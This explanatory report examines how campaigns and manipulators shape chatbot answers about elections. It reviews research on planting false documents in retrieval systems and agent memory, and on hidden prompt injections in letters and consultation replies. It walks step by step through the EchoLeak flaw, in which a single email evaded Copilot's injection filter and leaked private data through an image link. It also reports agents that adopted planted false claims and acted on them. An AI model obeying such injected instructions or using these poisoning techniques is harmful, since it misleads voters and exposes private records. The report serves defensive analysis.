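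The industry that sells this kind of advice calls it answer engine optimisation, also known as generative engine optimisation. Its methods are less reliable than the name suggests. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* scored campaign websites from New Jersey's 2025 governor's race on how well they would do in AI search. Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site scored 74 and Democrat Mikie Sherrill's 66, partly because hers relied heavily on JavaScript and kept policy papers in PDF files, which are harder for AI systems to index. Yet sites that Sherrill controlled supplied about half of the citations in Google's AI answers about her. Many of those citations were to her official congressional website, which her campaign site's score did not cover.

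Caucus AI, which advises on the subject, found that three chatbots all cited "Fish. Family. Freedom," the slogan of Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska. One of the company's founders told The Straits Times that it was still exploring why chatbots pick up some messages.

AI systems also do little to check who is behind a page. Anyone can register a web address that sounds like a newspaper's, and sites that cite one another can make one writer look like many. Suppose a reader believes that a source is twice as likely to report a claim about Rivera's record if it is true as if it is false. For n independent sources, the reader should then update as follows:

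odds after = odds before × 2ⁿ

If each independent report doubles the odds that the claim is true, reports from five independent local papers multiply the odds by 32, but five reports written by one person only double them. A language model, or a voter who sees five links, can overestimate the evidence by treating the five pages as independent agreement. Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes another operation whose content was cited through 437 different links on sites that reinforced one another. An audit found that 98 percent of the pages it examined let AI crawlers take unlimited text.

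An established site can also lend credibility to a claim. Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer. The company concluded that candidates can already insert information "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching", according to The Straits Times. Wikipedia's editors may soon remove a false sentence from an article that many people watch, but an article about a candidate for county commissioner may have no regular editors.

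### Why campaigns say they cannot stay silent

Campaigns argue that if they publish nothing for chatbots, other people will decide what voters read. Ciattarelli's experience supports this argument. When Campaigns & Elections asked Google's AI what he would do on health care, the answer cited none of his own pages. It drew on older sources, including Planned Parenthood and the New Jersey branch of the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, both of which had endorsed Sherrill. Ciattarelli had published his position, but deep in his site and in a format that AI systems do not read easily.

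Without information from campaigns, chatbots may have no answer to questions about minor offices. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's chief technology officer, worked with a candidate for the board of the Denver area's transit district. Chatbots often couldn't explain what the board did and told people it wasn't a real office, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). The candidate got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. This also helped his opponents and voters, which makes it the most persuasive example of the campaigns' argument.

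Haines told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them, but Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, disagrees. She told The Straits Times that the models change so unpredictably that even people who master some of the techniques will struggle to control the process. The Lloyd and BBC cases suggest that Haines is right about subjects with almost no other coverage. Ciattarelli's case fits Noveck's view better, because a candidate for governor competes with years of material that other people wrote.

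Campaigns also have reason to care because chatbots can persuade people, at least when built to do so. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, told Marketplace that conversations of about six minutes with such a chatbot had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement.

The argument against silence justifies publishing under one's own name, but political groups have used similar reasoning to support sites that look like news outlets. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a Democratic group that wanted a "relentless" local communications operation to "reshape local political narratives" in its target districts. The article describes this strategy as part of a wider trend of partisan content that passes for independent local journalism. If each side answers the other's supposed newspapers with its own, chatbots will find more pages about a race without any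 additional reporting.

### Disclosure, truth and identity

Three questions help to distinguish publicity from manipulation: whether the page's claims are true, whether the publisher is what it appears to be, and whether the page discloses who paid for it and what they want. The combination of answers varies across the cases.

| Case | Truth | Identity | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's question-and-answer page | No reported falsehoods | A candidate, under his own name | Clear from the campaign site |
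| The BBC journalist's post | Invented | A real journalist, writing about himself | Presumably kept the test secret |
| Partisan outlets in NewsGuard's audit | Varies by article | Look like independent local news | Varies by outlet |
| The 14-state network | Largely opinion | Looks like dozens of local outlets | Operator unknown |

Truth is not a sufficient test because campaigns also state opinions, such as "the stronger choice," which no fact-checker could call false. Judged only on truth, the network's typical sentence would be as acceptable as anything on Lloyd's page, even though the network is much more deceptive.

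The network is deceptive because its identity is false. Readers trust a newspaper's endorsement because they assume that a newsroom has compared the candidates, and an anonymous operator with several dozen websites does not deserve that trust. In the BBC hoax, by contrast, a real author made a false claim, so a rule that required only real names would have allowed it.

It is easy to confuse disclosing who owns or funds a news site with being honest about what kind of site it is. An openly conservative site is honest about what it is, even if it hides its donors. Another site might name its partisan owner at the bottom of a page but imitate a local paper everywhere else. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism raises this problem with the progressive Courier network, asking whether partisan media can be genuinely transparent local journalism.

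A deliberate falsehood or a false identity is enough to call a page manipulative. Missing disclosure is a weaker sign, because people may have good reasons to write about politics anonymously, for example if they are criticising a local sheriff, but it is still a reason to look more closely at a site.

These tests also apply to consultants' advice. CampSight advised Lloyd to post threads on Reddit so that chatbots would pick them up. This is ordinary campaigning if he posts as a candidate, but it is manipulation if a volunteer posts the same true statements while posing as an undecided voter.

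A wealthy campaign could pass all three tests and still crowd out its opponent by publishing hundreds of accurate pages. Experts told The Straits Times that well-financed candidates may try something like this. It would be unfair in the same way that unequal advertising budgets are, but the pages themselves would not deceive anyone about who was speaking.

The chatbot may then leave out who is making a claim, even when the original page made that clear. Visitors to Lloyd's site know they are reading a candidate's account of himself, but someone who reads the same claims in a chatbot's own words may take them for an independent assessment. Adding "according to his campaign website" would fix this. Naming the source would not help with the network's claims, because "according to Tarheel State Report" would make them more credible.

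Digital Trends reports that Google has expanded its spam rules to cover attempts to distort answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google would find it difficult to enforce this rule by looking at page format, because Lloyd's answers and the network's endorsements are both short, direct and written to match a voter's question. To tell them apart, Google would have to find out who published them.

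## Experiments that plant false documents in retrieval systems

Researchers who build their own retrieval system can add a false document, ask the same question with and without it, and see whether the answer changes. Auditors of commercial chatbots cannot do this. Success rates in these experiments range from 0 to 100 percent, depending mostly on what other documents the model was given.

### Two conditions for a planted text

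*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that most later work builds on. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves passages before it answers. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and adds a few texts to the system's knowledge base. The attacker cannot read the rest of the knowledge base or query the model. All the figures below come from the "black-box" version, in which the attacker also has no access to the software that ranks the texts.

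That software scores texts by their similarity to the question, as Alder County's assistant does. Zou and colleagues mostly used the dot product, which is the cosine formula without the division by the lengths of the lists. They found little difference between the two measures.

The system passes the k best-scoring texts to the model. A planted text must therefore meet a retrieval condition (it scores well enough to be among those k) and a generation condition (it leads the model to the chosen answer when the model reads it). The chance of a false answer is the product of the two:

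P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question will rank at the top but contains no false answer, while a text that only states the falsehood may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues gave each planted text one part for each condition, then tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The part that matched the question filled every retrieved slot, but the model gave the false answer only 3 percent of the time. The false statement alone filled about half the slots and produced the false answer 69 percent of the time. Together, the two parts produced it 97 percent of the time.

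### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per collection, and the system retrieved five texts per question.

| Collection | Texts in it | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

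Five texts make up about 0.0002 percent of the smallest collection, which makes the attack look astonishingly efficient. But a planted text does not compete with millions of others, only with the few honest ones that score best for the same question. If the system keeps k texts and the attacker wants m of those places, the weakest of the m planted texts has to beat the honest text that ranks

k − m + 1

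among the honest ones. Everything further down is irrelevant, however much of it there is. To fill all five places, the attacker's texts must all outscore the single best honest text. They usually did, filling 96 percent of the places on Natural Questions.

In most runs, then, the model was given only the attacker's texts and told to answer from them, so the attack's 97 percent success rate is unsurprising. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more than five texts, the results included genuine ones and the success rate fell. The rate was also lower for an agent that could search several times before answering, at 72, 58 and 52 percent on the three collections.

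### One planted page, then three, in Alder County

In a more realistic case, the model also receives some genuine passages. Suppose a resident asks Alder County's assistant for the last day to request a mail ballot, and the planted pages all claim that officials have extended the deadline to November 2. The software gives the following scores, which are invented for this example.

| Passage | Score | With one planted page | With three planted pages |
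|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page A | 0.91 | Kept | Kept |
| Planted page B | 0.88 | – | Kept |
| Planted page C | 0.86 | – | Kept |
| County notice for 2026 (October 27) | 0.84 | Kept | Kept |
| State rule (seventh day before the election) | 0.79 | Kept | Kept |
| County page from 2024 (October 29) | 0.77 | Kept | Dropped |
| Article about a neighbouring state (October 23) | 0.70 | Kept | Dropped |
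| Clerk's denial of the extension | 0.68 | Dropped | Dropped |

A single planted page is retrieved if it scores above the clerk's denial, the fifth-best honest passage, at 0.68. For all three to be retrieved, the weakest must score above the 2024 page, at 0.77. The county notice and the state rule are retrieved in both cases, so the model always has the correct date available. But when all three planted pages are retrieved, three of the five passages give the date as November 2.

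Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted to measure the effect of such majorities. With one planted text, the model gave the false answer to 44–54 percent of questions, depending on the collection. This rose to 78–84 percent with three planted texts and 99–100 percent with five. If Alder County's assistant behaved like that model, one planted page would mislead about half of the residents who asked, and three would mislead about four in five.

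### What counts as a successful attack

Those figures may overstate the danger of a single page because the researchers scored an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. A reply such as "the deadline is October 27, and reports of November 2 are wrong" would count as a success for the attacker, even though it rejects the false date.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one of Zou and colleagues' texts per question and tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. A second language model then judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, and by that measure the counts were 35 and 42. The judge gave no clear verdict on 9 of the HotpotQA replies, so the true count there may be somewhat higher.

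Zou and colleagues checked their scoring by hand and found few differences, but with five planted texts, the model usually had no honest passage to compare with the false one. The scoring rule matters more when sources disagree and the model discusses both sides. When one page in five is planted, around 40 percent is probably a better estimate of the endorsement rate than 50 percent, at least for a small model.

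The scoring rule can also change whether a defence appears to work. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, which filters retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, on HotpotQA. When they counted every reply that contained the false answer, the count stayed at 60 with TrustRAG in place. When the judge counted only replies that endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG reduced the count from 35 to 11. Many of the replies counted as failures under the first rule had mentioned the false answer in order to question it.

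The model endorsed the false answer more often when it was told to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The rate rose from 35 to 61 percent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 percent on Natural Questions. An elections office that adds such a warning to its assistant's instructions should therefore test whether the warning helps or harms.

### Harder retrieval and better attacks

Real systems usually cut documents into pieces before they rank them, and many use a second program, a reranker, to reorder the best results by how well each one answers the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that these steps weaken many older attacks. They measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives in its best piece:

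retention = best score of any piece / score of the whole document

A reranker reliably promoted pieces with a retention of about 0.70 or more. At the smallest piece size, 128, PoisonedRAG's documents had a median retention of 0.32, and all of them fell below that threshold.

The result seems odd for the original PoisonedRAG, because its false statements were only about 30 words long and should have fitted into a single piece. It probably applies better to longer documents, such as a fake news article that mentions the new deadline once, far from the words "mail ballot". It also offers little lasting protection, because Nie and colleagues then built an attack whose documents make sense piece by piece, and its median retention at the same size was 0.81. The endorsements on the supposed local news sites in 14 states already make sense piece by piece.

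Other researchers have reduced the number of texts an attacker needs. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) sets the same limit, and its attack still depends on both of Zou and colleagues' conditions. A single text is easier to place and harder to notice than five that agree closely enough to raise suspicion.

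### False write-ups that mislead security agents

A planted document can also change what an agent does. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for weaknesses in software. These agents retrieve the same public write-ups that human security analysts rely on, which explain how a flaw works and how to exploit it. Anyone can publish a write-up, and the researchers wrote plausible ones with a false technical claim at the centre, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

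The researchers' test agent searched a collection of 8,651 security write-ups by both keyword and meaning. They gave it 11 practice puzzles, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, and 11 real, publicly catalogued flaws. They ran it mainly on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 and repeated some tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In some tests they gave the agent the false write-up directly. In others they placed it in the collection for the agent to find, after removing competing correct write-ups where necessary. An attack counted as successful if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the planted text.

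When there were no competing write-ups, every model adopted the false claims. Claude adopted all five claims that the researchers compared across companies, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini each adopted all nine. The agents also acted on the claims. Some dismissed a real flaw as harmless, others pursued a route that did not exist, and others kept the right general idea but followed faulty steps.

In the tests on real flaws, Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a severe flaw from 2021. It accepted all seven false claims about how other software behaves when it runs, where the flaws had become public after the model's training. The remaining false claim, about a flaw in the database program Redis, had fooled an earlier model, but Opus 4.6 rejected it based on its knowledge of the relevant part of Redis.

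Park and colleagues attribute this pattern to what the agent can check a claim against. If the code in front of the agent contradicts the claim, the agent rejects it. If only background knowledge could contradict the claim, the outcome depends on the model. If the evidence is in neither the code nor the agent's background knowledge, the agent accepts the claim. They call the limit of what an agent can check the "verification boundary".

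The explanation is convincing, but the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers assigned real flaws to these levels partly according to whether the agent had adopted the claim, so the levels were bound to fit the results to some extent. The setting also mattered in one puzzle. When the researchers supplied its false write-up without competition, every model they tried accepted it, but an agent working through the full system found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. The agents could have gathered more evidence in other cases too, but none looked up the exact version of the software or tested how it behaved.

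When Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available material from those it could not, adoption of the false claims fell to zero or close to it in five puzzles that had fooled it every time. Dahal and Xiong's different result may be due to their prompt, which gave only a general warning, and their much smaller model. Park and colleagues gave the agent a specific task, and it could check claims against the program's source code. The same instruction would not reveal the truth to an agent that had no other evidence.

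### What this means for defending election systems

Suppose Alder County's IT staff use an agent to decide which security updates are urgent. A new flaw appears in the software behind the voter registration site, and the agent finds a write-up that falsely claims a built-in protection makes the flaw harmless. If the agent relies on the write-up, it puts the update at the bottom of the list and the site stays open to attack. This can happen without anyone touching the county's own systems or any voter receiving a false answer.

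Park and colleagues tested agents that try to exploit flaws, not agents that schedule updates, so applying their results to update scheduling is an inference. But both kinds of agent have to judge whether a flaw is exploitable, and the false write-ups corrupted that judgment in the agents tested. The danger is smallest for well-known flaws in common software and greatest in the days after a disclosure, before the manufacturer and independent experts have published their own analysis. Specialised election software may go without such analysis for longer, because fewer people write about it.

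When a strategy rests on a claim the agent cannot verify, Park and colleagues recommend treating the strategy as provisional and asking a human to review it. This also makes sense for an elections office, because a skipped update can expose the whole register, while an unnecessary one wastes some staff time. An agent could therefore be allowed to raise a flaw's priority based on a public write-up, but need a person's approval to lower it.

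### From forced exposure to competition

*Poisoning the Well*, from the software company Salesforce, comes closer to how a search agent behaves on the open web. It tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires several searches to identify an obscure person or thing. The agents searched a fixed collection, BrowseComp-Plus, rather than the live web. For each of 641 questions, the researchers generated a document supporting a wrong answer that another AI model had given.

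In the simplest version, researchers inserted the false document directly into the agent's search results. About 80 percent of the final answers then matched the attacker's, and accuracy fell from over 20 percent to nearly zero. The effect was about the same whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. Once they found a document that seemed to settle the question, they looked for confirmation and often gave the false answer even when they found none.

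The researchers then placed the false documents among more than 100,000 clean ones and left the agent to find them or not. The success rate for the larger model fell to 22.9 percent. Zou and colleagues' two conditions help to explain the drop. If the agent still believed the document 80 percent of the time when it found it, then

P(retrieved) ≈ 0.229 / 0.80 ≈ 0.29

The false document reached the agent for only about three questions in ten. Competition reduced the attack's success mainly by keeping the agent from seeing the document, and the model may have been just as easily misled as before when the document did appear. This is a rough estimate, because an agent that finds a document by itself may also have found better evidence.

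In a third test, the researchers assumed that the attacker did not know the full question. They broke each question into three facts and wrote one false document for each fact. The success rate was 18.5 percent, only a little lower.

BrowseComp makes the agents look more gullible than they would be on ordinary questions. Without any attack, the larger model answered only 21.9 percent of the questions correctly. The targeted documents lowered that by about 13 points, to 9.0 percent, and much of the attack's remaining success came from replacing one wrong answer with another. Some of the attacker's answers might have appeared without an attack, since other models had already made the same mistakes. Salesforce promotes its own protective software in the same article, but its results, including the much lower rate under competition, are specific enough to be useful.

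### False notes in an agent's memory

A false note planted once in an agent's memory can affect many later conversations, while a planted web page has to appear in the search results each time someone asks a question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore includes memory among the stores an attacker can poison, along with document collections and files, and notes that the effects can persist from one session to the next.

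AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases, combines a planted record with a trigger. According to Nie and colleagues, it adjusts the two together so that the system is more likely to retrieve the record when the trigger appears. Like the backdoor that Souly and colleagues trained into their models, it is awkward to use against voters. It is much easier to use against an agent that reads the office inbox, because the attacker can put the trigger in a letter.

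Plain false claims could also get into memory without a trigger. Suppose the Alder County agent reads the page about the extended deadline while answering one resident and saves the note "mail-ballot deadline now November 2". If it keeps the date but not the web address, a later check of its sources will not catch the error, because the claim now seems to come from the office's own records. Taking the page off the web will not remove the note, so the county has to find it and every answer that relied on it.

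### Why detectors of commands miss false claims

Most of these attacks contain no instructions to the model. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that security researchers have focused too much on hidden commands. An attacker can also manipulate an agent with false, biased or incomplete information, which Schlichtkrull calls an "attack by content".

Schlichtkrull notes that existing defences look for instructions in retrieved documents. Developers can train a model to notice these because a web page about ballots has no legitimate reason to contain instructions for an AI system. But such a page is expected to state deadlines. "Officials have extended the deadline to November 2" has the same form whether it is true or false, and language models can imitate the style of a reliable source. To detect a false claim, the agent has to look outside the page for other evidence about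 the claim and for information about who published it.

An agent searches to learn things it does not know, so it cannot solve the problem by refusing to believe what it finds. Alder County might really extend its deadline after a flood, and a good assistant should then change its answer.

Zou and colleagues' results support the claim that planted text can mislead a model by stating false facts, without commanding it to do anything. Their false statements worked for 97 percent of questions on Natural Questions and 99 percent on HotpotQA, while planted commands to give the false answer worked for 62 and 93 percent. Part of the gap on Natural Questions arose because the system retrieved the commands less often.

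Schlichtkrull also tested 19 models on 60 invented cases, ten of them about politics. In each case, an agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. On average, the models included 88.6 percent of the documents overall and 90 percent of the political ones. Claude Sonnet 4 included the smallest share overall, 61.7 percent, and six of the ten political documents. Larger models did not consistently include fewer misleading documents than smaller ones from the same company.

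The models passed on far fewer false claims when the researcher added evidence from outside the document. Averaged over the 19 models, the share passed on fell to 39 percent with a sentence that refuted the claim, 15 percent with a warning about the source, and 5 percent with both. The warning may have worked better than the refutation because it gave the model a reason to discount the whole document, while the refutation left it to choose between two conflicting statements.

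These defences were easier to use in the test than they would be in practice, because Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings in advance. On the morning after the Talarico accusation appeared, no published refutation existed for an AI tool to find. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the best automated fact-checking systems judge only 60 to 65 percent of real claims correctly. All 60 test documents were attacks, so the test did not measure how often a warning would lead a model to reject a true report from an unfamiliar local newspaper.

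People have already used such content against software outside the laboratory. Schlichtkrull cites reports of fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card that were meant to trick automated buyers and included a warning for human shoppers. The trick required only that the bots process the listing as genuine.

### How far the results carry over to elections

The size of the web gives voters limited protection, because a planted page has to outrank only the honest pages that best match a question. Zou and colleagues' attack still succeeded for 94 to 100 percent of questions against a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages. Some other experiments assume a more powerful attacker. *RAGuard* (2026), which tests a defence, assumes that 5 to 30 percent of the whole collection is false, a share that no plausible campaign could reach on the open web.

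Planting a false document in a collection is harder in practice than in the laboratory, where researchers can add their texts directly. On the open web, a new page with a perfect similarity score may still rank low, because search engines do not rank by similarity alone. To poison Alder County's document store, an attacker needs permission to add files or must exploit a careless employee. The laboratory success rates are therefore better evidence of what happens after a system retrieves a false page than of how often it will retrieve one.

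An attacker does not need to predict the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their texts, the attack's success rate fell only from 97 to 87 percent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 on MS-MARCO. Salesforce's documents about separate facts were nearly as effective as its targeted ones. Voters' questions are more predictable than those in either study, since thousands of people want to know the last day to request a ballot and there are few ways to ask.

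Competing official pages make the biggest difference to whether an agent accepts a false claim. Park and colleagues' agents rejected false claims about well-documented flaws but accepted false claims when the false write-up was the only one. A statewide rule that appears on many government sites resembles the well-documented flaws, while a new rumour about a county commissioner resembles the lone write-up. RAGuard's tests rely on the correct document being somewhere in the collection. In a data void that document may not exist, in which case ranking and filtering can't retrieve it.

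A stronger model helps only if it has information to reason from. It can apply the state rule in its context, count back seven days from November 3 and reject a page that gives a deadline other than October 27. This calculation can't disprove a page claiming that Alder County extended the deadline last week, because an extension is an exception to the rule and no model can know about one that recent from its training. Only the county or the state can refute the claim, which makes it similar to the false write-ups that misled even the newer models Park and colleagues tested.

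This difference suggests how election officials can word their notices. An AI system may favour a planted page that claims to be more recent over a notice that says "the deadline is October 27". A dated notice that says "the county has not extended the October 27 deadline for requesting a mail ballot" denies the rumour using the same terms, as the fact-checks of the Talarico accusation did. It is therefore more likely to meet both of Zou and colleagues' conditions, which apply to true pages as much as to false ones.

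## Hidden instructions in documents that public bodies process

An elections office can choose which websites its AI system searches, but it has to open registration forms and letters from anyone. A ministry that runs a consultation likewise has to consider the replies. If a language model reads this material first, a sender can include a command meant for the model rather than the official, which is called an indirect prompt injection. Planted documents can mislead a model with false claims alone, but a command can also change how the model treats other people's documents or make an agent take an action.

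Governments already use AI on text from the public. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that US agencies use it to analyse the thousands of comments that some proposed rules attract. National Law Review reports that one regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is testing a system that summarises comments and drafts responses. British civil servants have a tool called Consult that sorts consultation replies into themes. Its first live use covered more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. Scottish Government experts also reviewed the replies themselves and agreed with the tool in most cases. A full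 human review would probably also expose many hidden instructions, but it uses up the time the tool is supposed to save.

### Why a model cannot firmly separate a letter from an order

Suppose Alder County's assistant receives the instruction "Summarise this letter for the clerk", followed by the letter. Both end up in the same context, from which the model calculates the probability of each new token, or word fragment:

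P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model processes the county's instruction and the letter as a single sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to prioritize the operator's part, here the county's instruction, which makes a model less likely to follow a command in the letter. But this training only creates a tendency, and the model may still follow a command worded differently from those it was trained on.

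Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so the database never runs them. An expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never be as fully preventable as SQL injection.

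A clerk may never notice an instruction written in invisible type or in a letter's metadata, but software that extracts the letter's text picks up both. Peer reviewers also have to read what strangers send, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) cites evidence that academics have already hidden statements in their papers to manipulate reviews written by language models.

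### One injected opinion in a group of five

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis also tests how an injection can affect a summary of public opinion. It uses data from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom, in which groups of about five people wrote their views on a policy question and a language model drafted a statement of the group's common position.

Gudiño-Rosero took 62 of the questions, all beginning with "Should", and replaced one participant's opinion with an injected text. Seven fairly small models, including Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, wrote statements from the original opinions and from the altered ones. A separate classifier labelled each statement as agreement, disagreement or ambiguous. The main measure compares the two statements in each pair:

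misalignment rate = pairs whose label changed / all pairs

Gudiño-Rosero kept only pairs in which the original statement matched the group's majority view, to avoid blaming attacks for ordinary mistakes. This left about 35,500 pairs. A side had the majority if more than half of the opinions supported it, or if exactly half did and fewer supported the other side. Groups without a majority counted as ambiguous.

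The injected texts used five kinds of rhetoric, and blunt commands worked best.

| Type of injected text | What it does | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative order | Tells the model to abandon its task and argue for one position | Among the two highest |
| Impossibility of agreement | Tells the model to report that no consensus is possible | Among the two highest |
| Emotional appeal | Describes suffering or danger that only one position can prevent | Lower |
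| False authority | Invents endorsements from experts or institutions | Lower |
| Misleading statistics | Invents polls and research findings | Lower |

This is what one would expect if the model's main weakness is confusing a participant's text with the operator's instructions. But the comparison does not fully separate commands from persuasion, because many of the texts with invented experts or statistics also told the model what to conclude.

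The balance of opinion in the group made a large difference. Some injected texts were written to produce agreement with the proposal in the question, and others to produce disagreement.

| Original statement | Became agreement when the text pushed for it | Became disagreement when the text pushed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement | 58% | – |
| Agreement | – | 35.3% |

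Every model was more vulnerable when the group was evenly divided. With no clear majority for the model to follow, one injected text can decide the result. This is a problem for public bodies because a minister is most likely to rely on the summary when a question is close.

In nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, changed more statements than attacks that favoured those of left-wing parties supporting independence, such as the Scottish National Party. Gudiño-Rosero used a language model to extract these positions from the parties' 2024 manifestos. Part of the difference could arise because the manifestos take positions on different questions.

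### How much of the change the attacks caused

Even without any injection, 63 percent of LLaMA's statements and 56 percent of GPT-4.1 Nano's did not match the majority view. The same was true of 56 percent of statements by the Habermas Machine, the system from the original experiment. Some of these statements may be reasonable compromises, since a consensus statement does not have to take the majority's side.

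Keeping only the statements that matched the majority does not fully solve the problem. A model that matched partly by luck could easily fail to match on the second attempt, whatever the injected text said, and the misalignment rate would count that as a change. The injected text also replaces a genuine opinion. If a group supports a proposal by three to two, replacing one supporter's opinion leaves a tie, so even a model that ignored the injected text would have a reason to write a different statement.

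The direction of the changes is better evidence that the attacks worked. When the injected text pushed for disagreement, 49.2 percent of the ambiguous statements became disagreement, so at most 50.8 percent could have become agreement. When it pushed for agreement, 79.2 percent did. If the two sets of cases are otherwise comparable, the direction of the injected text made a difference of at least

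79.2 − 50.8 = 28.4 percentage points

That is a large effect for one text out of five. A real consultation may have thousands of replies, and the effect of one injected reply depends on how the software groups them. For example, if the software had given the model the 2,000 Scottish replies in separate batches of 50, one injected reply could have directly affected the treatment of only 2.5 percent of them. If the model had read each reply separately, an injection could have changed only the label of the reply that contained it.

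### Detection, structured opinions and counting

Gudiño-Rosero then built a three-stage defence for LLaMA 3.1 8B. In the first stage, another language model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, checks each opinion against written rules and replaces any suspected injection with a note that the opinion was deleted. In the second, software converts each remaining opinion into a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a short list of reasons, so the model that drafts the statement no longer receives the participants' wording.

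The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. LLaMA wrote six answers to each prompt. An answer earned points for following the required format, for resembling the statement written without an attack, and for matching the majority. The format required the model to list and count every participant's position before writing the statement.

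| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and reinforcement learning | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3 percent of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions, yet the misalignment rate fell by only ten points, to 47.7 percent. Since almost all the injected texts were gone, most of the remaining failures to follow the majority must have had other causes. The biggest improvement came when the model learned to count. Even with the full defence, 21.1 percent of ambiguous statements became agreement when the injected text had pushed for disagreement.

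So the defence fixed an accuracy problem at least as much as a security problem. Giving an untrained model a calculator to count the positions reduced the rate to 29.6 percent, while two other defences that trained the model to resist injections reduced it only to 46 to 47 percent. A public body counting the replies that support a proposal could use the model only to label each reply and have ordinary software count the labels. A wrong label would then change the count by only one reply.

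One drawback of the full defence is that it gave about 15 percent of statements a different label than the undefended model did, even when there was no attack.

The detector would probably lose its near-perfect score against a determined attacker. The attacks in the test were all readable by humans and fairly crude, and as Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges, attackers can study any public detector and write texts that it misses. The detector's rules also forbid participants to mention AI. That works for a consultation on school meals, but many honest replies to one on AI regulation would break the rule. Deleting suspicious replies is also a poor option for an agency that has to consider every comment. It could have an official read them instead.

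### When the system can also send data out

If the system is an agent, a hidden instruction could do more harm than distorting a summary. One in a letter could make the Alder County agent include other voters' details in its reply. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination of private data, untrusted input and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

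The risk of a data leak is manageable when an agent lacks any one of three capabilities: reading text from outsiders, searching private records, and sending information out. An agent that reads letters from the public but cannot access private records has nothing valuable to reveal. One that searches the records but reads only text written by staff is unlikely to receive a hostile command. If an agent reads both the letters and the records but cannot send anything out, an injected instruction may corrupt its summary, but the data stays in the office.

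A way out can be hard to recognise, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) how an outsider could have exploited it by sending a single email:

1. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injections did not catch them.
2. Copilot brought the email into its context, where it could also draw on the recipient's private data.
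3. The instructions made Copilot put some of that data into the web address of an image, in a form that its protection against suspicious links missed.
4. The recipient's software tried to load the image automatically and thereby sent out the data, by way of a Microsoft service that its security rules trusted.

The recipient did not have to click on anything. Copilot did not need permission to send email, because loading a picture was enough. An elections office that stops its agent from sending messages could still be exposed if the agent's answers can contain images or links that load automatically.

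Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. The flaw is evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used office product, and that several layers of protection can fail together.

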